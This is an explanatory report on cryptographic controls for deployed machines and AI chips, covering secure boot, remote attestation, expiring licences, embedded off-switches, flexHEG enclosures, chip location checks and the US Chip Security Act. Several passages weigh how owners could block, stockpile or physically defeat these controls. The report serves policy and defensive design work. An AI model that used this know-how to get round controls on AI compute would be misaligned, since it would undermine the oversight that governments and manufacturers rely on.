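# Can manufacturer-held cryptographic authorization reliably gate what deployed AI systems do?

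## How does a manufacturer keep control of a machine it has sold?

Under manufacturer-held authorization, a device acts only if it has permission signed with a key controlled by the manufacturer or a body the manufacturer answers to. By keeping the key after the sale, the manufacturer keeps some control over what the device does. Consumer electronics has relied on this arrangement for years. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a US think tank, gives some examples. iPhones do not install unauthorized applications, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Proposals for AI would apply the same arrangement to AI chips, robots and software agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools and accounts).

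The two sides hold very different things. An owner can open the machine, move it or cut its connection to the network. The manufacturer can do none of that from a distance, and has only a key. Often somebody else depends on the outcome: the people who share a pavement with a delivery robot, say, or a government that let a chip leave the country on conditions. (A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is better placed, since it can simply refuse a request.)

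A manufacturer's remote connection to a machine doesn't guarantee control, because the owner may be able to block it. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, put two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain to test what their makers could access (Fortune, 2025). According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the new Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could receive software updates over the air, while the three-year-old Dutch bus could not. Yutong also had access to the control system for its bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, and could in theory have stopped the bus. But Ruter found that the bus was easy to isolate, because its critical functions had a single connection to the outside, and that the operator could delay incoming signals to inspect them first. Ruter is now building both protections.

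### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A device can therefore check several gigabytes of software by calculating its hash and comparing that with the hash of the approved version.

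A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The manufacturer keeps one secret, the signing key, and publishes the other, the public key. It calculates a third number, the signature, from the signing key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use it to sign a new message. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from the US standards agency NIST, signatures are used to detect unauthorized changes and establish who signed. A signature can also serve as evidence to a third party, since the signer cannot easily disown it later.

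Digital signatures suit manufacturers because the machine needs only the public key. An owner who takes the machine apart and reads that key still cannot use it to sign anything.

However, a signature does not expire on its own, and copies of it are equally valid. If a manufacturer signs a permission in January and wants to withdraw it in March, the original and every copy will still pass the check in April. Much of a manufacturer's control system exists to deal with this.

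### Running only approved software

Secure boot is a start-up process in which the device checks each piece of software for a valid signature before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical sequence. When an iPhone powers up, its processor runs code from a read-only memory called the Boot ROM. This code cannot be changed after the chip is made. It includes Apple's public key, which the Boot ROM uses to check the signature on the next program, a loader called iBoot. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs, then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a stage fails, the phone enters recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer to restore it.

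A manufacturer's control over a phone it has sold depends on the first code the phone runs and the first key it uses, which together form the root of trust. Nothing verifies either of them before the phone uses them.

Android devices follow the same pattern, except that part of the checking continues after start-up. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, the device loads small sections of storage whole, calculates their hashes and compares them with signed reference values. If a section is too large to load whole, the device checks it piece by piece as it reads it.

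Signatures don't expire, so an old version of the operating system that the manufacturer once signed still passes the check, even if it has a known security hole. Android's rollback protection addresses this by recording the most recent version number in tamper-evident storage and blocking any version with a lower number from starting.

Apple also uses a live check, described in its *Secure software updates*. During an update, the device sends Apple's server the hashes of the software it is about to install, its chip's unique number, and a random value. If the hashes match a version that Apple still permits, the server adds the chip's number, signs the result and sends it back. The chip's number makes the reply useless on any other device, and the random value keeps anyone from reusing the reply later. Apple withdraws an old version by no longer signing it.

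Apple's control over which software a phone can install is already a fairly pure form of manufacturer-held authorization, but it operates only at installation. If a phone never updates, Apple's later decisions about which software to authorize don't affect it. Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that AI chips would have a similar gap, because a flawed release that the manufacturer once signed stays usable on any chip whose version counter has not moved past it. Secure boot controls which software may run but does not limit how long it may run.

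### Proving it to someone else

Secure boot does not report its result to anyone outside the machine. A remote party that needs to know the result must have remote attestation, a signed report of which hardware and software the machine is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general design for this as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It divides the work between a device, a verifier and a relying party.

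A protected part of the device measures the rest, typically by hashing it, and signs a report of the measurements with a secret attestation key that stays inside the device. The verifier has a list of acceptable hashes and a statement in which the manufacturer vouches for the device's key. It judges the report against a policy, and the relying party uses that judgement to decide what to allow. In one of the document's examples, a bank's computer does not transact with another system unless that system is known to be in good order. The device can carry the verifier's signed verdict and present it where needed, like a passport. Or it can give its raw report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier for a background check.

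A device could pass a check on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and present Monday's report again. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a challenge, an unpredictable random number that the device must include in what it signs. The number shows that the report was produced after the challenge was sent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the device's state may change immediately after it produces the report. On Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, the signed measurement covers the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

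Attestation also gives up the advantage that made signatures so attractive, because it needs a secret key inside the machine, where secure boot needs only a public one. The person holding the machine may have strong reasons to extract that key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets it can forge reports, so in many uses the device's own user or owner must not be able to extract it.

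An attestation report doesn't stop anything by itself, either. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind much of this hardware, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody looks. Some action has to depend on the result. In the RFC 9334 design, the relying party treats a device as non-compliant until a good result arrives. In the system that Asad and Grunseid measured, the AI chip releases the keys for its encrypted session only after its attestation succeeds. Used this way, attestation is a gate, a check that must succeed before a device or program can perform an action.

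### Why the off-switch has to be a licence that runs out

A manufacturer that wants to stop a machine already running genuine software could send it a signed "stop" command. The signature would prove that the command was authentic, but the owner could block the command before it reached the machine. Ruter, for example, can shield its buses from Yutong by holding back the messages, without breaking any cryptography. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) similarly concludes that there is no reliable way to deliver an "off" signal to a shielded AI chip in an unknown location with no internet connection.

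A manufacturer can keep control by making the machine stop by default and run only while it has a current licence, a signed permission that expires. To shut the machine down, the manufacturer simply doesn't renew the licence. An owner who blocks the manufacturer's messages blocks only these renewals, so the machine still stops when the licence expires. To keep it running without the manufacturer, the owner would have to produce a valid signature without the signing key.

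Websites have been moving toward shorter-lived certificates for reasons unrelated to disputes over ownership. A browser recognises a genuine site by its certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. If a thief copies the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, or declare it invalid, but many browsers and other checkers never act on the revocation. McPherrin (2026), writing for the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and says that it can leave anyone relying on the certificate exposed until it expires, up to 90 days later. Let's Encrypt therefore now offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. They remain optional because not every site has automated its renewals. Default lifetimes are also getting shorter, and industry rules will cap them at 47 days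 from March 2029 (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). Revocation can fail even when nobody is trying to block it, so a manufacturer should expect it to be less reliable against a hostile owner.

All this assumes that nobody can forge a renewal, which depends on the mathematics behind the cryptography. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that the internet uses. *OpenAI, Anthropic* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the companies see no immediate threat. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), from a security newsletter, says they have not disclosed which algorithms are affected or what an attack would cost. It adds that Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' keys of one common type, ECDSA P-256, in March 2027.

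A browser can change its signature algorithm with an update, but a machine whose public key is stored in unchangeable memory cannot, so an algorithm fixed at the factory has to stay secure for as long as the machine is in use. A newer algorithm is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no system in production was affected. For chips, Petrie suggests building in several kinds of check that rely on different algorithms, which would at least keep an attack on one algorithm from defeating all of them.

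### A delivery robot with a seven-day licence

Suppose a grocer buys a delivery robot with the manufacturer's public key in read-only memory, an attestation key in a protected chip, and a countdown timer that the owner cannot reset. The timer is harder to provide than it may seem, because many trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from whoever runs the machine, have no trustworthy clock of their own, as Birkholz and colleagues observe. Each licence lasts seven days, and the robot requests a new one every day at noon.

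| Message | Sender | Contents | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Robot | Its device number and a new random number, A | Ties the eventual licence to this request |
| Challenge | Manufacturer's server | A new random number, B | Makes any older report useless |
| Report | Robot | Device number, hashes of its software, A and B, signed with the attestation key | Shows which robot is asking and what it has loaded |
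| Licence | Manufacturer's server | Device number, A and "seven days", signed with the manufacturer's signing key | Permits this robot, and no other, to carry on |

When the licence arrives, the robot checks the signature, its own device number and the number A. If all of them match, it sets the timer to seven days, rather than adding seven days to the time left. If it added seven days every noon and used up one, it would have about half a year stored after a month, and refusing it new licences would have no effect until that time ran out. Petrie raises a related worry about AI chips, that owners might save up unused licences to use when approvals stop.

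Third parties can use the same exchange, acting as the relying party in the passport arrangement. For example, a block of flats might open its door only to licensed robots. The door sends its own random number, the robot signs it and shows its current licence, and the door checks the signature and the licence.

Suppose a licence arrives at noon on Monday the 1st and runs until noon on Monday the 8th. At eleven on Tuesday morning the manufacturer decides this robot must stop. At noon the robot sends its request and gets no licence. It keeps delivering groceries until noon on the 8th, six days and an hour after the decision.

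If instead the manufacturer has no reason to stop the robot, but its servers fail at eleven on Tuesday, the robot gets no licence when it sends its request at noon. It keeps delivering until the following Monday. If the servers are back by Sunday, the grocer never notices the failure. Otherwise, the robot stops even though the manufacturer did not intend it to.

The two stories end the same way because the robot receives nothing in either. A signed refusal would let the robot tell them apart, but the owner can discard the refusal. If a licence lasts *L* days and the robot renews it every *r* days, the time left when renewals cease is between *L* − *r* and *L* days. A refused machine may keep running for that long, and a compliant machine can survive an outage of the same length, so a shorter licence stops refused machines sooner but also makes compliant ones more vulnerable to outages. With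 *L* = 7 and *r* = 1, the time left is six to seven days. With a one-day licence renewed hourly, the manufacturer can stop a dangerous robot within 24 hours, but a day's outage halts every robot it has ever sold.

Frequent renewal helps a little. A machine that is refused renewal can still run for up to *L*, but every compliant machine is sure to survive a longer outage. Ignition interlocks, breath-testing devices that keep a drunk driver's car from starting, are a real example of infrequent renewal. CT Mirror (2026) reported that some drivers in Connecticut must have theirs recalibrated every 25 to 30 days or lose the use of the car. A calibration is maintenance, not a signed licence, but it expires like one, and these drivers renew it once per period, when it falls due.

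On 14 March 2026 a cyberattack hit Intoxalock, which makes the devices, and the company paused some of its systems. Some customers whose date came up in the following days could not start their cars. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) put the number at thousands. In Connecticut the company estimated that 7 to 10 per cent of its roughly 6,000 customers (420 to 600 people) had fallen due. Service resumed on 22 March. In an eight-day outage, the robots would have run normally for six days, and then the whole fleet would have stopped during the seventh.

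Intoxalock's remedy was to have service centres grant 10-day extensions from 18 March, although not at that time in Michigan or Washington, according to its status log (Intoxalock, 2026). Emergency extensions are sensible, but they add another power to issue permission, which someone has to hold and might misuse.

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when it cannot check permission, and fail-open if it carries on. An owner can defeat a fail-open control by unplugging the robot's antenna, but a strictly fail-closed robot stops whenever it loses its signal, even in a tunnel. The expiring licence is a compromise that lets the machine run for seven days without renewal and then stops it. How long the licence should last depends on how much harm a machine that has been refused renewal could do before it expires, compared with the harm of stopping all the other machines that lose contact.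 Proposals for AI chips differ widely on the length. Petrie suggests licences valid for days, to leave time to restore communication, while *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives three months as an example of an adjustable interval between compulsory updates.

Six days is too long to wait to stop a robot with failing brakes. The manufacturer would instead send an ordinary stop command, and the grocer would let it through because he doesn't want an accident either. The licence is meant for cases where the owner would block that command.

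### Four tests

An arrangement like the robot's licence can serve as oversight only if four questions beyond the message format have good answers.

1. Is the check unavoidable? The exchange at noon achieves nothing if the owner can replace the part that enforces it, reset the timer, or get the same work out of a machine that has no gate.
2. Are the keys safe? A thief with the manufacturer's signing key can license every robot in the fleet, and a thief with one robot's attestation key can report whatever software the manufacturer hopes to see. If the manufacturer loses the signing key outright, no robot gets another licence.
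3. Does it measure the right thing? The report identifies the robot's software by its hash, and as the Trusted Computing Group says, a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. Approved software may still drive into someone.
4. Is the key holder entitled to obedience? Ruter regards its supplier's access as a risk and is building defences against it, and it is hard to call that illegitimate when the buses carry Oslo's passengers. The same defences, in the hands of an owner whose machine endangers other people, would look quite different.

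A scheme is reliable if a machine can perform the gated action only when it has valid permission, and always can when it does, whatever the owner tries. It is durable if this stays true for the machines' whole working life, even if keys leak, new flaws are discovered or the manufacturer disappears.

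## Which signed-permission schemes exist or are proposed for AI chips?

An AI chip can help its manufacturer hold a buyer to conditions by reporting its location, reporting what software it has loaded, or refusing to run without permission. Only the last method works like the delivery robot's seven-day licence. Public debate often confuses these methods. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, the company replied that they contain no kill switches. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* pointed out at the time that tracking a chip does not require a kill switch.

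No AI chip on the market needs a renewable licence to run, though some can already report their location and software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, and classes off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

### Chips that only report

The usual way to locate a chip is to time its replies. Suppose a customer says that a chip is in Malaysia. A server at a known place nearby sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs with a key stored inside it and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but making it look nearer is much harder as long as the key stays inside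 the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore say that better protection for the key would make the method more trustworthy.

The result is a rough distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Washington research centre, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always from Singapore.

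Estimates of the cost differ. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both are small compared with the trade the scheme is meant to police. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months.

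Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already uses server data and communication delays to judge whether AI chips are where they should be. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date.

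Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer deploys. If a chip stops appearing in it, Nvidia has a reason to ask questions, but the chip can keep working. The tool should therefore make it harder for an established cloud company to move its chips quietly. It will probably do less to stop the route that the researcher Erich Grunewald described to Transformer, in which a shell company legally imports chips into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

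Chips that report what software they are running have been on sale for longer. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks that its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) is signed, and produces attestation reports. Nvidia built these features to protect customers who share a cloud. A 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, quoted by Ansari, warns that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A cloud customer may be able to accept that risk because the cloud company has a reputation to protect, but a government worried about smuggling has to assume that the chip's owner is the attacker.

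### A licence check in firmware

A firmware update may be the quickest way to make AI chips require a licence to run. In Petrie's 2024 proposal for offline licensing, the manufacturer adds a licence check to existing chips this way. Petrie estimated that this could be possible within a year on chips with three fairly common features. The chip must verify its firmware, so that the owner cannot install a version without the check. It must have rollback protection, so that the owner cannot return to an earlier signed version without it. It must also have secure memory that survives a loss of power, so that the owner cannot simply wipe what the chip has recorded.

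In April 2024, Petrie also saw a commercial reason for the scheme, since a manufacturer might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. A later hardware version would need the same laws and approval process, so governments could set them up early. Two years later, Ansari still listed licences enforced on the chip as a matter for research and development.

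RAND's 2024 report describes a gentler version in which, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip would keep running at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips would then perform like 100, too few to train a leading AI model, though an honest owner might still be able to find out what had gone wrong. RAND likened the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which Intel unlocks features of processors that customers already have. The comparison suggests that the basic idea is practical, but it is weak evidence of security, because defeating an export licence would gain an attacker a whole cluster rather than a few processor features.

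The main weakness of a firmware check is that it is a single point of failure. Petrie wrote in 2025 that such a mechanism could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Of the two more ambitious designs, one addresses this by putting the check inside a sealed box, and the other by making thousands of copies of it.

### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record what the chip does and block what the rules forbid. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a circuit would wipe the secrets inside, including the key that signs the chip's reports. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie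 and colleagues propose keeping this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A flexHEG could allow some jobs and refuse others, whereas a firmware licence only controls whether a chip may run at all. If three devices train the same AI model, for example, each issues a signed receipt for the calculations it contributed, and the guarantee processors add these up. They can then prove to an outsider that training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. They could also stop training at that limit unless the developer had a current operating licence, which an authority might grant for a fixed time after an audit.

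A flexHEG whose licence had lapsed could fall back on a simple set of restrictive rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together, instead of shutting down. An ordinary business that missed a renewal could then keep using its chips within those limits, unlike the Intoxalock customers who could not start their cars.

The design leaves open who sets the rules. It could be the chip's owner, or a group of states that all have to agree. Owners could also commit their chips to a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that they cannot take it back. Or the chips could enforce no rules and only produce evidence.

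Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect strong physical security to take several years, and early versions may have to compromise on it. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by governments. They have dropped the original idea that chips would check every rule themselves and tell the authorities nothing. They now think that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of who has which chips and where. A country that makes its own chips could gradually leave any agreement by producing chips without the second processor.

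Ansari adds two engineering concerns. The whole scheme depends on a single enclosure, although one enclosure is easier to strengthen than a whole chip. Nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all traffic through another processor would slow an AI chip, and the slowdown could matter a great deal to buyers.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch design, from September 2025, would build thousands of small circuits called security blocks into the chip, with no need for the box. Each block would check licences independently and control a minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Petrie describes a cycle that every block goes through.

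1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks and sends them to whoever authorizes its use, probably by way of the owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is built permanently into its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches its own number. If both are right, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
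5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

The allowance is a number of operations, so the block does not need a trustworthy clock like the delivery robot's. But a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance, and each licence adds to whatever is left. The authorizer therefore has to ration licences to prevent stockpiling, which the robot's timer rules out.

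The random numbers are long enough that an old licence should never work again. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a block's next number matched any of them would be around 1 in 10²⁵. The traffic is also modest, though perhaps larger than Petrie suggests, since ten thousand 16-byte numbers come to 160 kilobytes and the paper gives about 10 kilobytes. Petrie accepts that even 10 kilobytes could worry the operator of a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet, because secrets could leave by the same route.

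Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. This assumes that each block uses a compact signature-checking circuit of around 9,000 logic gates, which comes to just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate.

Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget, considerable hardware expertise and no state backing from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, so the design has to make unlocking cost more than that. Stopping a government that openly attacks chips in its possession is harder, and Petrie treats it as an ambitious goal.

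In computer security, the attacker usually has the advantage, because a defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie argues that putting thousands of blocks on a chip reverses this. Getting past one block frees only a small part of the chip, and the rest still halts. To use the chip normally, the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the circuits beside them. If an attack works on any given block 99.9 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of it working on all 10,000 is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

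The argument depends on the attempts being independent. That is reasonable for physical tampering, where the attacker has to tamper with each block separately, but not for weaknesses the blocks share. A design mistake would be repeated in all 10,000 blocks, and a thief with the authorizer's signing key could produce valid licences for every block, so in either case the attacker again needs to succeed only once.

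Petrie proposes varying the blocks on each chip in more than their signature algorithms. Some would use a secret shared with the authorizer, and a few would need no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the licences reveal a little at a time. Petrie estimates that after five years of use, guessing a licence for a block of this last kind would still take about a year. The variety helps, but blocks with shared secrets lack a major advantage of the main design, which is that the chip holds nothing worth stealing.

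If a chip needs every block to work, a fault in any one of them would also stop legitimate use. With a one-in-a-million chance of a fault per block per year, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail each year. Petrie acknowledges this risk and expects ordinary chip-design techniques to keep it down. They may well do so, since chips already contain billions of transistors that mostly work.

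Petrie estimates the size of the blocks from published circuits and lists likely attacks with countermeasures, but does not report building or testing one. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers added the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need. The extra size seems manageable, because blocks five times larger would still occupy only 2.5 per cent of an H100. It is harder to determine how well the blocks would resist an expert with a laboratory, and that would require testing real chips.

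### How long it would take

In Ansari's April 2026 ratings, the reporting functions are well ahead of the rest. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Locating chips by timing their replies, in software | Near-term |
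| Locating chips with tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state holding the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG records of what a chip has done | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

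Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop hardware that meters or limits a chip's work, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, the first such chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until the first ones arrive, new chips could have at most a firmware check. Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because the approach relies on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to change that.

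Ansari thinks that requiring tamper-proof chips is too strict a standard. Ordinary companies would mostly attack the software, which existing methods can largely protect. Better-funded groups might attack some chips physically. A state could defeat almost any individual chip, but defeating thousands would be impractical, so the greater danger is that it would insert a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing. Against states, Ansari recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations.

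That standard is easier to meet, but a scheme that meets only that standard reveals violations rather than preventing them. It suits a treaty whose members let inspectors in. It would do little about smuggled chips, which inspectors are unlikely to see.

### What Congress is about to require

The United States is close to passing the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705), though it concerns where chips are. The bill dates from May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" for checking whether someone has diverted them illegally. The original bill allowed 180 days. Amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026), dated 28 June, keeps the one-year deadline.

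The March definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and includes periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce would choose the mechanism and could require only that an auditor count the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and a smuggler who knows the date can prepare.

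House and Senate leaders have agreed to add the act to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July a news item republished by Senator Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026) reported that the Senate version would include it along with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add all three. As of 4 December the package had not been released or become law, so its wording could still change.

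The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

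Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, so his word alone would not settle the matter. Nvidia's announcement, within three weeks of the interview, that overseas neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence, and it makes it hard to argue that this kind of tracking is infeasible. The association would have a better case against location checks that must withstand a hostile owner with tools. Ansari also considers such checks unready.

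Another objection is that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports on them and buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that those competitors were still far behind in quality and scale. The objection would be stronger if the competitors caught up, and stronger still if the reporting chips could also be switched off from abroad.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says that Nvidia has "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company can stop it alone. He asked for a partnership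 between industry and government but did not propose requiring chips to have permission to run.

Foster is planning a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Tracking could not enforce this, because an unlicensed chip would have to stop working. If Congress wanted the requirement soon, the realistic option would be a firmware check like the one Petrie proposed in 2024, which has a single point of failure that later designs try to remove.

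## What does a valid signature prove about what an AI system will do?

Under a bill like Foster's, somebody would have to decide which machines get a licence, and signed reports from those machines would be the obvious evidence. People may want to use such a report to answer four questions, and cryptography can help with the first three.

| Question | What can answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
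| Who approved the software? | A signature that matches the approver's public key | Whether the approver judged well |
| Which software did the machine load? | A signed hash | How that software behaves |
| How much computation did it use? | A signed reading from a meter | What the computation was for |
| Is its conduct acceptable? | Somebody's judgement of what it did | Whether that judgement is right |

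The first three require only comparing or counting numbers, which processors do very well. The fourth depends on meaning and circumstances. For example, the same list of which neighbours are away this week is useful to both a postman and a burglar.

### One model, two instructions

Suppose a company runs an approved AI model on a server that produces attestation reports. On Monday an employee asks the model for a letter reminding customers about unpaid invoices. On Tuesday another employee asks for a letter telling the same customers that the company has changed banks, and supplies a private account number. The model writes both letters. The server loaded the same software on both days, so the two reports contain the same hashes, differ only in the verifier's random number, and both pass.

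Even a signed receipt for every request would not show whether the system behaved well. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes such a receipt, containing hashes of the request, the response and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The receipts for an honest letter and a fraudulent one would differ, but both would be valid, and the hashes alone would not reveal which letter was fraudulent. Tsyrulnikov warns that the model's hash "proves byte-level identity, not model correctness, bias, or safety".

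The receipts are still useful because a customer who kept Tuesday's letter could calculate its hash and show that this model had produced it. The cryptography takes only about 37 millionths of a second per receipt on an ordinary cloud server. But someone has to read the letter to see what is wrong with it, and by then the customer has it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, audit logs and trusted execution environments have the same limit. They can faithfully record or run whatever an agent does, but they cannot verify that its intent was legitimate.

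### Attesting more about the model

One response is to measure more than the weights. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system for "property attestation", in which a machine proves how a result was produced. It covers dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), testing, and answering questions singly or in a long chat. For a single answer, the machine signs hashes of the model *M*, the question *q* and the response *r*, among other things. These support the claim that *r* = *M*(*q*), meaning that this model gave this response to this question, which is true of both letters.

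Training data is often too large for protected memory, and training reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M converts each record, along with its position in the dataset, into a large number. It multiplies these numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. With toy values of 5, 7 and 11 and a prime of 13, the product is 385 and the remainder is 8, whatever order the records arrive in. If someone alters a record or moves it to another position in the dataset, the result will almost certainly change.

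Chantasantitam and colleagues tested this on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Measurement and attestation took up at most 5.6 per cent of the time when they trained a small model, and at most 2.3 per cent when they fine-tuned larger ones. A 50-question session with Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, took 256 seconds instead of 227. A much shorter test of single questions took 43 seconds instead of 15. Both took about 29 seconds longer, nearly all of it spent hashing the model and the other inputs and outputs, so the delay matters little in a long session. The researchers assumed that nobody would physically tamper with the hardware.

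A "proof of evaluation" may be the most useful part for oversight. It ties a test score to one exact model and one exact set of test questions, so a developer cannot substitute a different model's score. A regulator could rely on the score without running the test, but would still have to decide whether the questions were the right ones.

Standards for this kind of evidence are at an early stage. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a draft from a Huawei engineer, lists facts that an AI agent could attest in a common format, including a hash of its model, an identifier for its training data, a hash of its policy on inputs, its owner, its capabilities and the online services it may call. The model's hash is stronger evidence than the list of capabilities, because anyone with the model file can check the hash, while the capabilities are text labels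 that somebody wrote, and a signature shows only who vouches for them.

None of the items measures conduct. The document is also only an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired on 27 August 2026 with its security considerations section still empty. An earlier draft by Ken Huang (2025), *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, tried to cover what agents can do, but it has expired too. Messous says the newer draft differs in specifying "measurable, cryptographically verifiable claims rather than abstract capabilities". That seems the right choice for a technical standard, though it leaves out what agents can do, which a regulator would most like to know.

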